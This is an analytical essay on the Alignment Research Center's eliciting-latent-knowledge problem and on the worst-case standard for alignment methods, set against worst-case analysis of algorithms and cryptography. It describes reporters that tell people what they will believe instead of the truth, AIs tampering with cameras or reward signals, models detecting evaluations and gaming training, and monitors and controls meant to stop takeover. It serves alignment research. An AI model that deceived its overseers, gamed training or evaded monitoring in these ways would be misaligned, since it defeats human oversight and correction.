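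Christiano and his colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program and a computer to run it on. Working out the program's rules through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch it produce pictures of themselves walking around, and might recognise within a few years which parts of it corresponded to people and objects. But Christiano and his colleagues want to describe how people would know they had found the right correspondence, for any network the breaker might choose. Without such a description, the builder still has a network that predicts well and no way to tell a translator from a simulator.

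Christiano and colleagues call this subproblem ontology identification, an ontology being the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. When the Alignment Research Center announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A convenient example is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but the researchers consider such a neat mismatch unlikely. They worry most about messy mismatches, where some of the AI's reasoning corresponds to no concept a person would recognise.

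### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since better labels don't separate the two reporters, the builder turns to how the reporters compute their answers. Training can minimise a sum of two terms,

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the questions, $R$ is a penalty on some feature of the reporter, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same $L$, so training should prefer the one with the lower $R$.

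**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people think. The direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's network, which sounds much simpler. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human network. If the simulator takes $c$ parameters to specify and the translator takes $k(n)$ for a predictor with $n$ nodes, a complexity penalty favours the translator only while $k(n) < c$. The breaker therefore chooses a predictor for which $k(n) > c$.

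Christiano and colleagues make the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Suppose this grid is the whole world, and its inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks every cell. To report whether an object is present, the direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of this description grows in proportion to the number of cells in the object. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and their length grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the human simulator is therefore simpler than the direct translator.

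**Computation time.** To answer a question, the human simulator has to do inference across the human network, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Again, a large enough predictor can make the translator the slower of the two. With $10^{13}$ nodes, the translator may have to check a great many of them to answer even a simple question, and in the Game of Life it has to compare every cell in a pattern.

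The builder has a better reply here than in the case of complexity. Inference can be extremely hard, and the translator can reuse work that the predictor has done, so its advantage might grow with the predictor too. The breaker therefore has to claim that the training questions don't require very hard inference in the human network. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are certainly infeasible, but the predictor probably couldn't make them either, so they would give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't enough by itself, though they can't rule out that a cleverly designed set of questions would make it work. They would also be satisfied if the fastest reporter at least used direct translation as one of its tools, because they think they might be able to extract the translator from it.

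The builder tries penalising reporters for depending on results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator relies on the forecast of the video, which comes at the end of the predictor's calculations, while the direct translator can use earlier results. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later rips, the translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will reveal the theft. But the breaker can reverse the order of events. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor can now compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen, so the penalty favours the simulator, which answers "the diamond is safe".

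A reporter that really translates what a predictor knows should stop making sense when attached to a different predictor. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to testing a suspect Chinese interpreter with a recording in Japanese. An interpreter who translates it just as fluently is making things up. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it wasn't. The check requires a stored description of that predictor, but the description is short if the predictor is a vast network built from a few repeated rules, as a model of physics might be.

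**Consistency.** In the memory example, the human simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, averaged over all the videos the predictor expects. It almost never reports both together, although they would coincide about 6% of the time if they were independent. The builder can penalise this suspicious pattern. The breaker responds with a reporter that adjusts its answers to hide the pattern. Choosing the right adjustments requires a model somewhat better than the human one, perhaps twice the size, which is a small addition if the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks far from watertight.

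The penalties leave the builder better off than the labels did, with some ideas that the breaker has weakened but not defeated. Christiano and colleagues disagreed about whether a worst-case solution is possible, and Christiano gave it perhaps a 50% chance. ARC later described one or two counterexamples to each of several proposals from other researchers, and ran a prize contest for new proposals.

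### The objection that nobody reasons with a Bayes net

Neither trained networks nor people work by doing inference in a single Bayes net. Both use rules of thumb, different models for different situations, and probably methods nobody has thought of. A builder might therefore want to dismiss all these counterexamples as unrealistic.

Under the worst-case standard, that is no defence, because a predictor that reasons this way is possible. This reply will persuade only people who already accept the standard, but Christiano and colleagues give other replies. They expect a realistic predictor to do something like Bayes net inference at least some of the time. They also tried several other simple test cases, including, in an earlier version of their work, systems that reason by logical deduction, and found that similar counterexamples applied.

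Their best argument is that the test case is easy. We can say what an honest reporter would do in a Bayes net, and in the Game of Life we can write it out as a program. It would be strange if a method failed here but worked for a messy network, where nobody can say what an honest reporter would do. That is a good reason to treat failure in the simple case as a warning. It doesn't show that the method would fail in practice, because the method might rely on some feature of real networks or real people that the Bayes net leaves out. The rules let the builder name the missing feature and demand a test case that includes it.

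Messiness might also delay a method's failure. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets of up to $10^9$ parameters might keep working up to $10^{12}$ parameters in a real network, because most of those parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. Success in the simple case would be much less conclusive than failure is. The breaker would move on to messier kinds of reasoning, and at some point the builder would need experiments.

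Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects from the opposite direction, in comments that *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* quotes at length. He worries that an AI's abilities might suddenly improve by some route other than gradient descent, much as human technology built up through culture rather than genes. The AI might then invent concepts that the reporter can't interpret, just when its answers matter most. Christiano and colleagues consider networks that learn or plan for themselves, but mostly in an appendix, because they think the simpler problem has to come first. They couldn't say whether matching up concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

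## Worst-case analysis in computer science and how far the analogy goes

The breaker's practice of rejecting a method over one bad case comes from theoretical computer science. Theorists there usually judge an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, by the input on which it does worst. If $T(A, z)$ is the number of steps that algorithm $A$ takes on input $z$, its worst-case running time on inputs of size $n$ is the maximum over all of them:

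$$T_{\text{worst}}(A, n) = \max_{|z| = n} T(A, z)$$

The average-case running time is an expected value instead, so it depends on a probability distribution $D_n$ over the inputs:

$$T_{\text{avg}}(A, n) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_n}\big[T(A, z)\big]$$

Theorists need some summary of this kind because one algorithm rarely beats another on every input. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) compares two ways of sorting a list. Insertion sort takes time proportional to $n$ if the list is already in order, but up to $n^2$ otherwise. Merge sort takes time proportional to $n \log n$ on any list. Insertion sort is faster on sorted lists, but merge sort has the better worst case.

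### Sorting a thousand items

Quicksort, another sorting algorithm, picks one item as a pivot and compares every other item with it. Smaller items go before the pivot and larger ones after it, and the algorithm then treats each of the two parts in the same way. A pivot near the middle splits the work in half. But if the pivot is the largest item, 999 comparisons on a list of 1,000 achieve nothing except putting that one item in its place. If every pivot is this unlucky, the total is

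$$999 + 998 + \dots + 1 = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

This happens, for example, when the algorithm always takes the first item as its pivot and the list is already sorted.

*The Quicksort algorithm and related topics* (2015) also derives the average. Take the two items that belong in positions $i$ and $j$ of the sorted list, with $i < j$. Quicksort compares them only if one of the two is the first pivot it picks from positions $i$ to $j$, because a pivot from between them would send them to different parts. There are $j - i + 1$ items in that range, so the probability is $2/(j-i+1)$. Adding this up over all pairs gives

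$$2(n+1)H_n - 4n, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

For 1,000 items that is about 10,986 comparisons, roughly a forty-fifth of the worst case.

If the algorithm picks pivots by position, this average holds only when all orders of the list are equally likely, and real lists are often partly sorted. Picking pivots at random removes the need for that assumption. The same calculation then applies to every list, because the algorithm itself supplies the randomness. The algorithm can still make 499,500 comparisons on a list of 1,000 different items, but the probability is below 1 in $10^{2266}$.

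Theorists accept a guarantee that covers every input but allows a tiny chance of a bad run, because they know exactly how large that chance is. Training an AI also involves random numbers, which the developers generate, but they don't know what share of those numbers would lead to a dangerous model.

### What a guarantee over all inputs is good for

A worst-case guarantee requires no assumption about which inputs an algorithm will receive. That suits a general-purpose tool such as a programming language's default sorting routine, whose designers can't know what people will use it for.

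Such guarantees can also be added together. If a program sorts 50 lists of up to 1,000 items, and no list can take more than 499,500 comparisons, then the sorting takes at most 24,975,000 comparisons in total, whatever the rest of the program does. An average of 10,986 comparisons per list sets no such limit, because the rest of the program might produce the lists that the routine sorts slowly.

Roughgarden describes three uses for analyzing algorithms: predicting how an algorithm will perform, ranking algorithms, and giving researchers a target when they invent new ones. He thinks worst-case analysis predicts well only when running time varies little between inputs of the same size, and he considers it middling for ranking. It has been very successful as a target, and researchers pursuing it have invented thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful in practice.

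### The eavesdropper nobody expects

Roughgarden criticises worst-case analysis for treating every input as if an adversary had chosen it to defeat the algorithm. He finds this "rather paranoid and incoherent" except in security applications. In cryptography, for example, the worst case may actually occur because an attacker is looking for it.

But cryptographers don't have to believe the adversary exists either. In his post on worst-case thinking, Buck Shlegeris uses the example of the invention of public-key cryptography, where the question was whether two people can communicate privately if an eavesdropper reads every message they send. His imagined cryptographer agrees that usually nobody is listening, but finds the assumption simple and convenient. A scheme that defeats the eavesdropper also works in every less hostile situation. If no such scheme exists, people learn that they must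 keep eavesdroppers out some other way.

Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often make pessimistic assumptions for the same reason. For example, someone can look for a competitive alignment method without believing that the world will completely fail to coordinate on AI. This is a good argument for including improbable worlds, but Shlegeris makes it with the proviso that nobody has yet convinced him that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible.

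### From stories about secrets to a definition

Christiano's main precedent for reasoning from informal failure stories also comes from cryptography. In *My research methodology* he describes the field's early method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. Cryptographers only gradually turned these stories into formal definitions such as semantic security.

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) contains an early statement of the goal. An adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext (the encrypted message) should not be able to obtain any information about the original. No public-key scheme can achieve this literally, because the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message. An attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message in every possible way until one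 matched the ciphertext.

The journal version of 1984, by Goldwasser and Micali, in *Probabilistic Encryption*, closes the gap by limiting the attacker's computing power. Anything an efficient algorithm can work out about the message from the ciphertext, an efficient algorithm must also be able to work out without it. In modern notation, for every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient algorithm $A'$ that never sees the ciphertext, such that for every distribution of messages $m$ and every property $f$,

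$$\Pr\big[A(pk, \mathrm{Enc}(m)) = f(m)\big] \le \Pr\big[A'(pk, |m|) = f(m)\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

Here $pk$ is the public key, $|m|$ is the length of the message, and $\varepsilon(k)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for any constant $c$ as the key length $k$ grows. The property can be anything about the message. Examples in *Semantic Security*, a commentary on the work, are whether the last bit is 0 and whether there are twice as many 1s as 0s.

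The definition has to cover partial information because an attacker can sometimes learn a message without breaking the cipher in the ordinary sense. Suppose a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, and an attacker suspects that the message is either "yes" or "no". The attacker can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme prevents this by using random numbers, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts.

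Christiano adds that the researchers who defined interactive and zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true, also began with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning". Cryptographers still sometimes return to informal stories when they need a new definition.

Informal stories can lead to exact definitions, but it's less clear that stories about misaligned AI will. Messages, ciphertexts and algorithms were mathematical objects from the start, so "learns something about the secret" could become "computes $f(m)$". Nobody has yet found a similar translation for "deceives its developers", and Christiano and colleagues had to leave even "knows" to human judgement.

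The finished definition is also less strict than the alignment standard. It covers only efficient attackers and allows a small chance of failure, $\varepsilon(k)$. Goldwasser and Micali prove that extracting information is hard "on the average", not for every key. Their proof relies on the unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a large composite number with unknown factors. Christiano also allows explicit assumptions, but he has no counterpart to $\varepsilon(k)$, because nobody can calculate how improbable a bad world is.

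In the comments, Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had Dai. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems quite easily, and that systems fail mostly because people don't give security enough priority. He expected that, for almost any existing system with a security proof, he could quickly find attacks the proof doesn't rule out. This is encouraging about people's ability to find flaws if they try, but less so about what a proof, or a long run of failed attempts to find a counterexample, would establish about a real AI. Christiano granted that concrete cases of analyses going wrong in subtle and surprising ways might make him more pessimistic.

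### The algorithm that should have been slow

The best-known case of worst-case analysis being misleading is in linear programming. An example of a linear programming problem is planning a factory's production to make the most profit from limited labour and materials. In general, the problem is to maximise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, where $x$ lists the quantities to choose, $c$ gives the value of each, and the rows of $A$ and $b$ give the limits.

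The allowed choices in a linear program form a shape with flat sides, and if a best choice exists, there is normally one at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the objective. A pivot rule decides which way to go when several directions would help. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's size, and people routinely solve problems with millions of variables.

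In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the method is terribly slow. Their shape is a slightly squashed cube in $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{maximise } x_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad \varepsilon x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{j-1} \ \text{ for } j = 2, \dots, d$$

With $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the corners are $(0, 0)$, $(1, \tfrac14)$, $(1, \tfrac34)$ and $(0, 1)$. The method could go straight from the first corner to the last, which is the best, but it could also pass through the other two, because $x_2$ rises at every step of that route too. Each extra dimension doubles the number of corners on the longer route, so a method that follows it takes $2^d - 1$ steps. At a million steps a second, a problem with 50 variables would take about 36 years.

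In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved a much better guarantee for a rival to the simplex method. He showed that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. But *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) notes that the ellipsoid method's typical running time turned out to be close to its worst case, and much slower than the simplex method is in practice. Anyone who compared only their worst cases would therefore have chosen the method that is slower in practice.

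Although worst-case analysis was a poor guide to which existing algorithms worked best in practice, the search for a good worst case led to a useful new one. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced a method that was guaranteed to run in polynomial time and was also fast in practice. Its descendants, the interior-point methods, compete with the simplex method today.

Worst-case analysis sometimes can't rank the options. A computer keeps a few pages of data in fast memory and has to discard one whenever it needs a page that isn't there. For any fixed discard rule, an adversary can always request a page that is missing, so every rule fails on 100% of requests in the worst case. In practice, discarding the least recently used page generally works best, because programs tend to return to data they have just used, but worst-case analysis doesn't capture this advantage. The alignment standard has the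 same weakness, since two methods that each fail in one world both fail it, even if one is far safer.

### Adding a little noise

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed an explanation for the simplex method's speed. An adversary still chooses the worst possible problem, but small random changes then alter its numbers before the algorithm starts. The smoothed running time is the largest expected running time the adversary can force:

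$$\max_{\bar A, \bar b, c} \ \mathbb{E}_{\hat A, \hat b}\big[T(\bar A + \hat A,\ \bar b + \hat b,\ c)\big]$$

The entries of $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data are scaled so that each row of $(\bar A, \bar b)$ has length at most 1. Smoothed analysis becomes worst-case analysis as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, and average-case analysis when the noise is much larger than the data. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. The usual interpretation is that a slight disturbance destroys the structure that makes the slow problems slow.

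Their first bound was polynomial but enormous, at $O(\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86})$ for $d$ variables and $n$ constraints. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, brought it down to

$$O\big(\sigma^{-1/2}\, d^{11/4} \log(n)^{7/4}\big)$$

Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies the first bound by $10^{60}$ and the new one by 10. Bach and Huiberts also constructed problems on which any simplex method needs at least on the order of $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{1/2} \ln(4/\sigma)^{-1/4}$ steps, so the dependence on $\sigma$ can hardly improve further. Part of their advance was to randomize the algorithm, as quicksort does when it picks pivots at random. Their method starts from a corner that is best for a randomly chosen objective, then gradually changes that objective into the real one.

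However, a bound for noisy problems explains real performance only if real problems resemble noisy ones. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that they don't. In most practical problems, fewer than 0.1% of the entries of $A$ are nonzero, while Gaussian noise makes every entry nonzero. If the noise affects only the entries that were already nonzero, at least one well-known pivot rule is still slow on the Klee–Minty cube. Small changes to real data can also invalidate a solution. In one constraint from a standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the non-round coefficients made the original solution miss the required value by 150% on average.

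Bach and colleagues instead began by reading the code and manuals of simplex programs and talking to developers. They found that every major modern program itself adds small random changes to the limits $b$, of about the size of the error it tolerates (commonly around $10^{-6}$). By including these changes in their analysis and assuming the problem is suitably scaled, they proved a polynomial bound on the expected number of steps without adding noise to $A$. They insist on settling the assumptions by observation before looking for a bound.

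A smoothed version of the alignment standard would count a failure story only if the failure still occurs after small changes to the story. Christiano already does something similar by hand. When his story about an AI that simulates atoms proved inconsistent, he checked similar stories without the inconsistency and found that the training method still failed in them. But nobody has the distribution of small changes to a world needed to calculate an expected value, and the simplex case shows how much the result depends on choosing the right distribution.

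### A graph and a story about the world

Christiano accepts that his method differs from ordinary theory in a way that will make theorists harder to persuade. For them, a worst case might be a particular graph (a set of points and the connections between them) on which an algorithm runs slowly, and that graph can be written out in full. Christiano's worst cases are stories about the world, which always leave almost everything out.

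Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree. Theorists also start with something vague, such as a graph made of two dense clusters joined by two connections, and explain roughly why the algorithm would fail on it. They rarely write out the whole graph. They trust the sketch because they have turned many such sketches into exact cases, and he concedes that this gives them better-grounded intuitions than his. He also says his stories can be exact where it matters. For instance, if the AI in a story reasons by logical deduction, he may be able to specify the formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

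This is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness. Christiano and colleagues even worked out a case in the Game of Life, and they treat a counterexample that is hard to make precise as a sign that they have gone beyond what their intuitions support.

The main difficulty with the analogy is that a counterexample in alignment rests on a conjecture about training, however precisely it is specified. In computer science, once a theorist has written out the graph, anyone can run the algorithm on it and count the steps. The simplex method is provably slow on the Klee–Minty cube, whether or not anybody ever meets that cube in practice. But a fully specified human simulator shows only that a bad reporter fits the training data, not that gradient descent would produce it.

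Conjectures of this kind have been too pessimistic before. Roughgarden points out that researchers once dismissed problems like training a neural network as computationally intractable, yet simple descent methods often solve them quickly. Networks with far more parameters than training examples could memorise the examples, yet they often do well on new ones. In both cases a bad outcome was possible in principle, but training mostly avoided it, for reasons theorists are still working out. This doesn't show that training will also avoid deceptive models, but it does show that the possibility of a bad outcome can be a poor guide to what gradient descent does.

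The cryptographic comparison is weaker here too, because nobody is choosing the world. Shlegeris argues that gradient descent isn't trying to kill anyone, so if a few dangerous models could get through training, the concern is how common they are rather than whether any exist. In the diamond example, the AI's search for plans acts much like an attacker once the owner relies on a bad reporter, but no such search determines which reporter training produces. Christiano told Dai that alignment seems to be more about not introducing an adversary in the first place, and that he wasn't sure the cryptographic game would play out the same way.

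The simplex method is an imperfect precedent for his critics as well. People knew its worst case was misleading because they had already solved many real problems with it. A slow run would also have wasted only time. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems much more capable than today's, and if one failed, its developers might not be able to stop it and start again.

Christiano's use of the worst case is closest to Roughgarden's third use, as a target for inventing methods. Christiano and colleagues compare their builder-and-breaker game to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. However, a proof or experiment can show that the people who carried it out were wrong, while a failure story can do so only when the builder and the breaker agree that it is plausible.

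## The argument from not knowing what training will produce

Computer science offers precedents for the worst-case standard, but precedents alone don't show that alignment researchers should adopt it. The main argument for adopting it starts from ignorance. Developers don't know what their training will produce, so they would be safer with a method that works whether they know or not. The argument has four premises:

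1. Whether most alignment methods work depends on facts about what neural networks learn, and those facts could turn out either way.
2. Nobody can know these facts in advance for models much more capable than today's.
3. Developers who learn them late may have no time to respond.
4. A method that works in every admitted world doesn't depend on them.

The conclusion is that researchers should look for a method that works in every world consistent with the training data. All four premises could be true even if no such method exists. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible.

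### What today's methods depend on

Christiano gives a recent version of the first premise in *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post explaining why he came back to run the organisation. He asks what would make each of the main kinds of alignment research fail.

Some researchers study how misalignment arises during training, so that they can adjust the training and improve the odds of good generalisation. This helps only if the adjustments change how the model generalises. Christiano worries about training-gaming, where a model aims for whatever behaviour training is most likely to reinforce. If very capable models end up doing this however developers set up the training, the methods that rely on such adjustments all fail.

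Others build monitoring and controls meant to make an AI's attempt to take over fail, whatever its goals. The first premise still applies to these, because whether they work depends on how capable the model is compared with its overseers. Nobody knows when such controls will fail, but Christiano notes that even optimists typically expect them to fail eventually, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after an AI they don't trust has pointed it out.

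Researchers also work on detecting misalignment, but detection can reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. Developers who found misalignment would go back to adjusting the training or tightening the controls, and by then neither might work.

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. One commenter thought this far too optimistic. He saw most current alignment work as building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and he didn't think any technique now in use had a chance of scaling much further. Christiano counts that kind of work among the existing methods and is more hopeful about it. Neither disputes that the methods' success depends on how the facts turn out, but they expect different outcomes.

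Christiano's estimate also leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle be good enough. He thinks developers could push them much harder than they do, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

### Can experiments settle it in advance?

One reason for the second premise is that the models in question don't exist yet, and today's may be too weak to show the problem. Christiano and colleagues worry that developers may urgently need the answer to a problem soon after experiments on it become straightforward. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that training environments used for real products have led to egregious misalignment when models learned to collect reward in unintended ways, but it describes even this as the easy version of the problem.

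Another reason is that a capable model may detect when it is being tested. According to *Returning to ARC*, AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated. A model whose only goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so testing more of its behaviour would be little help. If training happened to drift towards such a model, its good results would reinforce the drift, and more training might make it smarter without correcting its goals.

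Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that the uncertainty is large but thinks experiments can greatly reduce it. He argued this in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a post by Abram Demski about the builder-and-breaker game.

Turner's example also involves a diamond. Developers take a network already trained on a large amount of data by prediction and imitation, and they reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. A breaker will say that the network might come to care about the reward signal instead, and tamper with it. Turner guesses that a network at this stage knows about training processes in general but doesn't model its own in detail. If the first updates strengthen decisions based on its concept of a diamond, those decisions already earn the reward, so further training does little to strengthen a motive to seek the signal itself.

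He admits that the guess may be wrong, but it concerns the inductive biases of networks and the details of training, which researchers can study now. They could locate the concepts that drive the network's early decisions, then observe how reinforcement learning affects them.

Turner complains that breakers tend to conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning obviously won't work, instead of asking which settings would cause the feared outcome and which would prevent it. Builders then have to design around a danger that may not be real. After a few rounds, they are exploring what he calls "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", having assumed that the most promising approaches won't work.

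Part of Demski's answer is that people mistake counterexamples for predictions. A newcomer who reads a lot of alignment research might think researchers are confident that AI systems will seize control of their own reward signals. The breaker only claims that reward signals can't rule this out. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on it happening, the breaker would object that it might not.

Demski also says that if the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. The builder can also answer with probabilities. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker says they could all land tails. With ten fair coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a plan that must not fail, but with billions of coins it is negligible. Demski adds that one improbable counterexample may suggest many others like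 it, which could together be too probable to dismiss.

Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and agreed that most of his point was that experiments can resolve some of what the players argue about.

However, Demski's coin example supports the game better than it supports the worst-case standard. A builder who dismisses the case where every coin lands tails as too improbable is breaking the rules set by Christiano and colleagues. Demski himself offers the probabilistic version as an alternative to worst-case reasoning. Turner's complaint therefore still applies to the strict standard, which does make builders design around improbable dangers.

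The rest of the disagreement was about how far experimental results apply to much more capable systems. In the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski admits to a bias against experiments for this reason. He compares extrapolating from them to guessing what the land looks like over the next hill when you can only check this side. He is specifically concerned that a large enough network, even with random starting values, already contains smaller networks that happen to compute many different things. Some would pursue what the developers want and others would model the training process and pursue reward, so something in the training has to favour the first kind over the second.

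Turner doubts that training would favour the reward-seekers. Early training reinforces simple features that help on many examples, such as edge detectors in vision, and these influence what the network learns next. A model of the training process, and perhaps deception, might come later. He also objects that Demski's argument would count against any loss function, including a hypothetical perfect one. Demski replies that he would consider the problem of deceptive models basically solved if someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out networks that model their own training. As far as he knows, people have tried to argue that some measure does this, but nobody has succeeded.

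I think Turner has the stronger argument about method if the claim is that researchers should run the experiment before abandoning the approach. But an experiment on a small model can rule out a world containing a much larger model only if the two models generalise in similar ways.

 This similarity is an assumption, which the builder can state openly and researchers can partly test by comparing models of different sizes.

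Christiano has since moved some way towards Turner. In *Returning to ARC* he says that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods, and that it should now be the large majority of alignment work. He also guessed in 2016 that future AI would be a large neural network coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and trained by reinforcement learning, and he finds that this describes the systems of 2026 well. So people can foresee some facts about how developers will build AI ten years ahead, but the second premise is about what the systems will learn.

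### Finding out late

The third premise goes back to a fear Christiano and colleagues described in 2021, that a method which works for human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards. Any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once AI becomes superhuman in a few key areas. Developers might get no clear warning until the danger was close, and faster progress would leave them even less time.

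In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, efforts to slow things down would probably gain months or years. He thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even in response to dramatic evidence of severe risk. Immediate threats would occupy much of people's attention. AI systems would help with the research, but their strategic and conceptual work might still be "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. Even good answers might be so unfamiliar that people couldn't understand them quickly enough to trust them.

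The obvious objection is that developers who wait will have seen how their methods fail and will have better AI to help them. The Alignment Research Center grants on its home page that practitioners may be able to adapt before the failures become catastrophic.

Christiano doesn't expect to learn much from watching the methods fail. He sees no conceptual surprise in going from a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward to one that would try to take over the US government, because the second does the same sort of thing with more intelligence. This answers the objection reasonably but weakens the second premise. If the dangerous behaviour is already visible in a milder form, researchers can study it now, as Turner recommends. To keep both premises, Christiano has to say that today's experiments can show the problem without showing which remedy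 will still work on a smarter model.

The third premise is only that there *may* be no time, which justifies preparing early but not dropping everything else. Christiano doesn't propose that, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan in case more ordinary methods fail. Given his numbers, the argument supports having some researchers work to the worst-case standard while most of the field does other work.

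### One bad model or many

The fourth premise is true almost by definition, provided that $W$ leaves out none of the ways the facts could turn out.

A method that doesn't depend on what training produces can still depend on other facts. Christiano says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that he wants ARC's methods to work even if competitive training reliably produces training-gaming. He sees other approaches as bets that developers can change how a model generalises without losing much performance. ARC's approach relies on a different bet, that finding explanations for a network's behaviour is not too much harder than training the network, and he gives it less than even odds. An advantage of ARC's bet is that failure would be easier to notice, because researchers can tell when they have failed to find an explanation, while a training-gaming model could look like a success.

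Shlegeris raises a different problem in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He imagines an unaligned AI proposing actions and ten smart people checking them for hidden dangers. The AI will probably come up with something bad that they miss. Only a tiny share of its possible actions would be devastating, but that doesn't help, because the AI is looking for those actions.

Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't search for a model that will fool anyone, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are. Shlegeris says that if half the models it might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving. He had been confusing the two situations until shortly before he wrote the post.

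To put this in symbols, let $B$ be the set of dangerous models that could get through training, and $Q(m)$ the probability that training produces model $m$. The probability of ending up with a dangerous one is

$$p = \sum_{m \in B} Q(m)$$

An opponent who could choose the model would need only one member of $B$. Gradient descent does not select the model this way, so $p$ could be tiny even if $B$ has a billion members, or close to 1 even if $B$ has only one.

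This also means that you can't determine $p$ by counting the members of $B$. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects on these grounds to the claim that there are vastly more possible schemers (models that play along in training to gain power later) than models with certain other motives. The commenter says that counting arguments are invalid unless they come with an account of which models neural networks tend towards.

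*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* itself predicts what a model will be like from two things: how strongly training selects for the behaviour that a pattern of thinking causes, and how likely the pattern was to begin with, its prior. The post compares this to Bayesian updating. If $s(m)$ stands for the strength of selection and $\pi(m)$ for the prior, then on the simplest reading

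$$Q(m) \propto \pi(m)\, s(m)$$

Two models that behave identically throughout training have the same $s$, so their relative odds depend only on $\pi$. The direct translator and the human simulator are such a pair when the labels are perfect, so more data of the same kind would not change their relative odds.

A defender of the worst-case standard can reply that $p$ is one of the facts nobody knows. Suppose $p$ is one in a million if networks generalise in one way and 0.9 if they generalise in another, and developers give the second possibility a 1% chance. The overall probability of a dangerous model is then

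$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.009$$

Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely possibility. Shlegeris is right that frequency is what matters, but a low frequency can reassure developers only if they know which possibility is real.

This reply works for breakers who describe a whole world in which training tends to produce the bad model, but not for those who only point out that a bad model exists. Christiano and colleagues are somewhere in between, since they exclude the reporter that suddenly outputs "banana" but worry about the human simulator merely because gradient descent might find it. If everyone agreed that $p$ was below one in a billion in every admitted world, rejecting the method would be strange.

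### Other reasons to assume the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes an opponent from an unlucky draw in a list of six reasons why someone might assume that things will go as badly as possible. Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that these reasons address two separate questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. The worst-case standard concerns the second question, and only one of the six reasons fully supports it.

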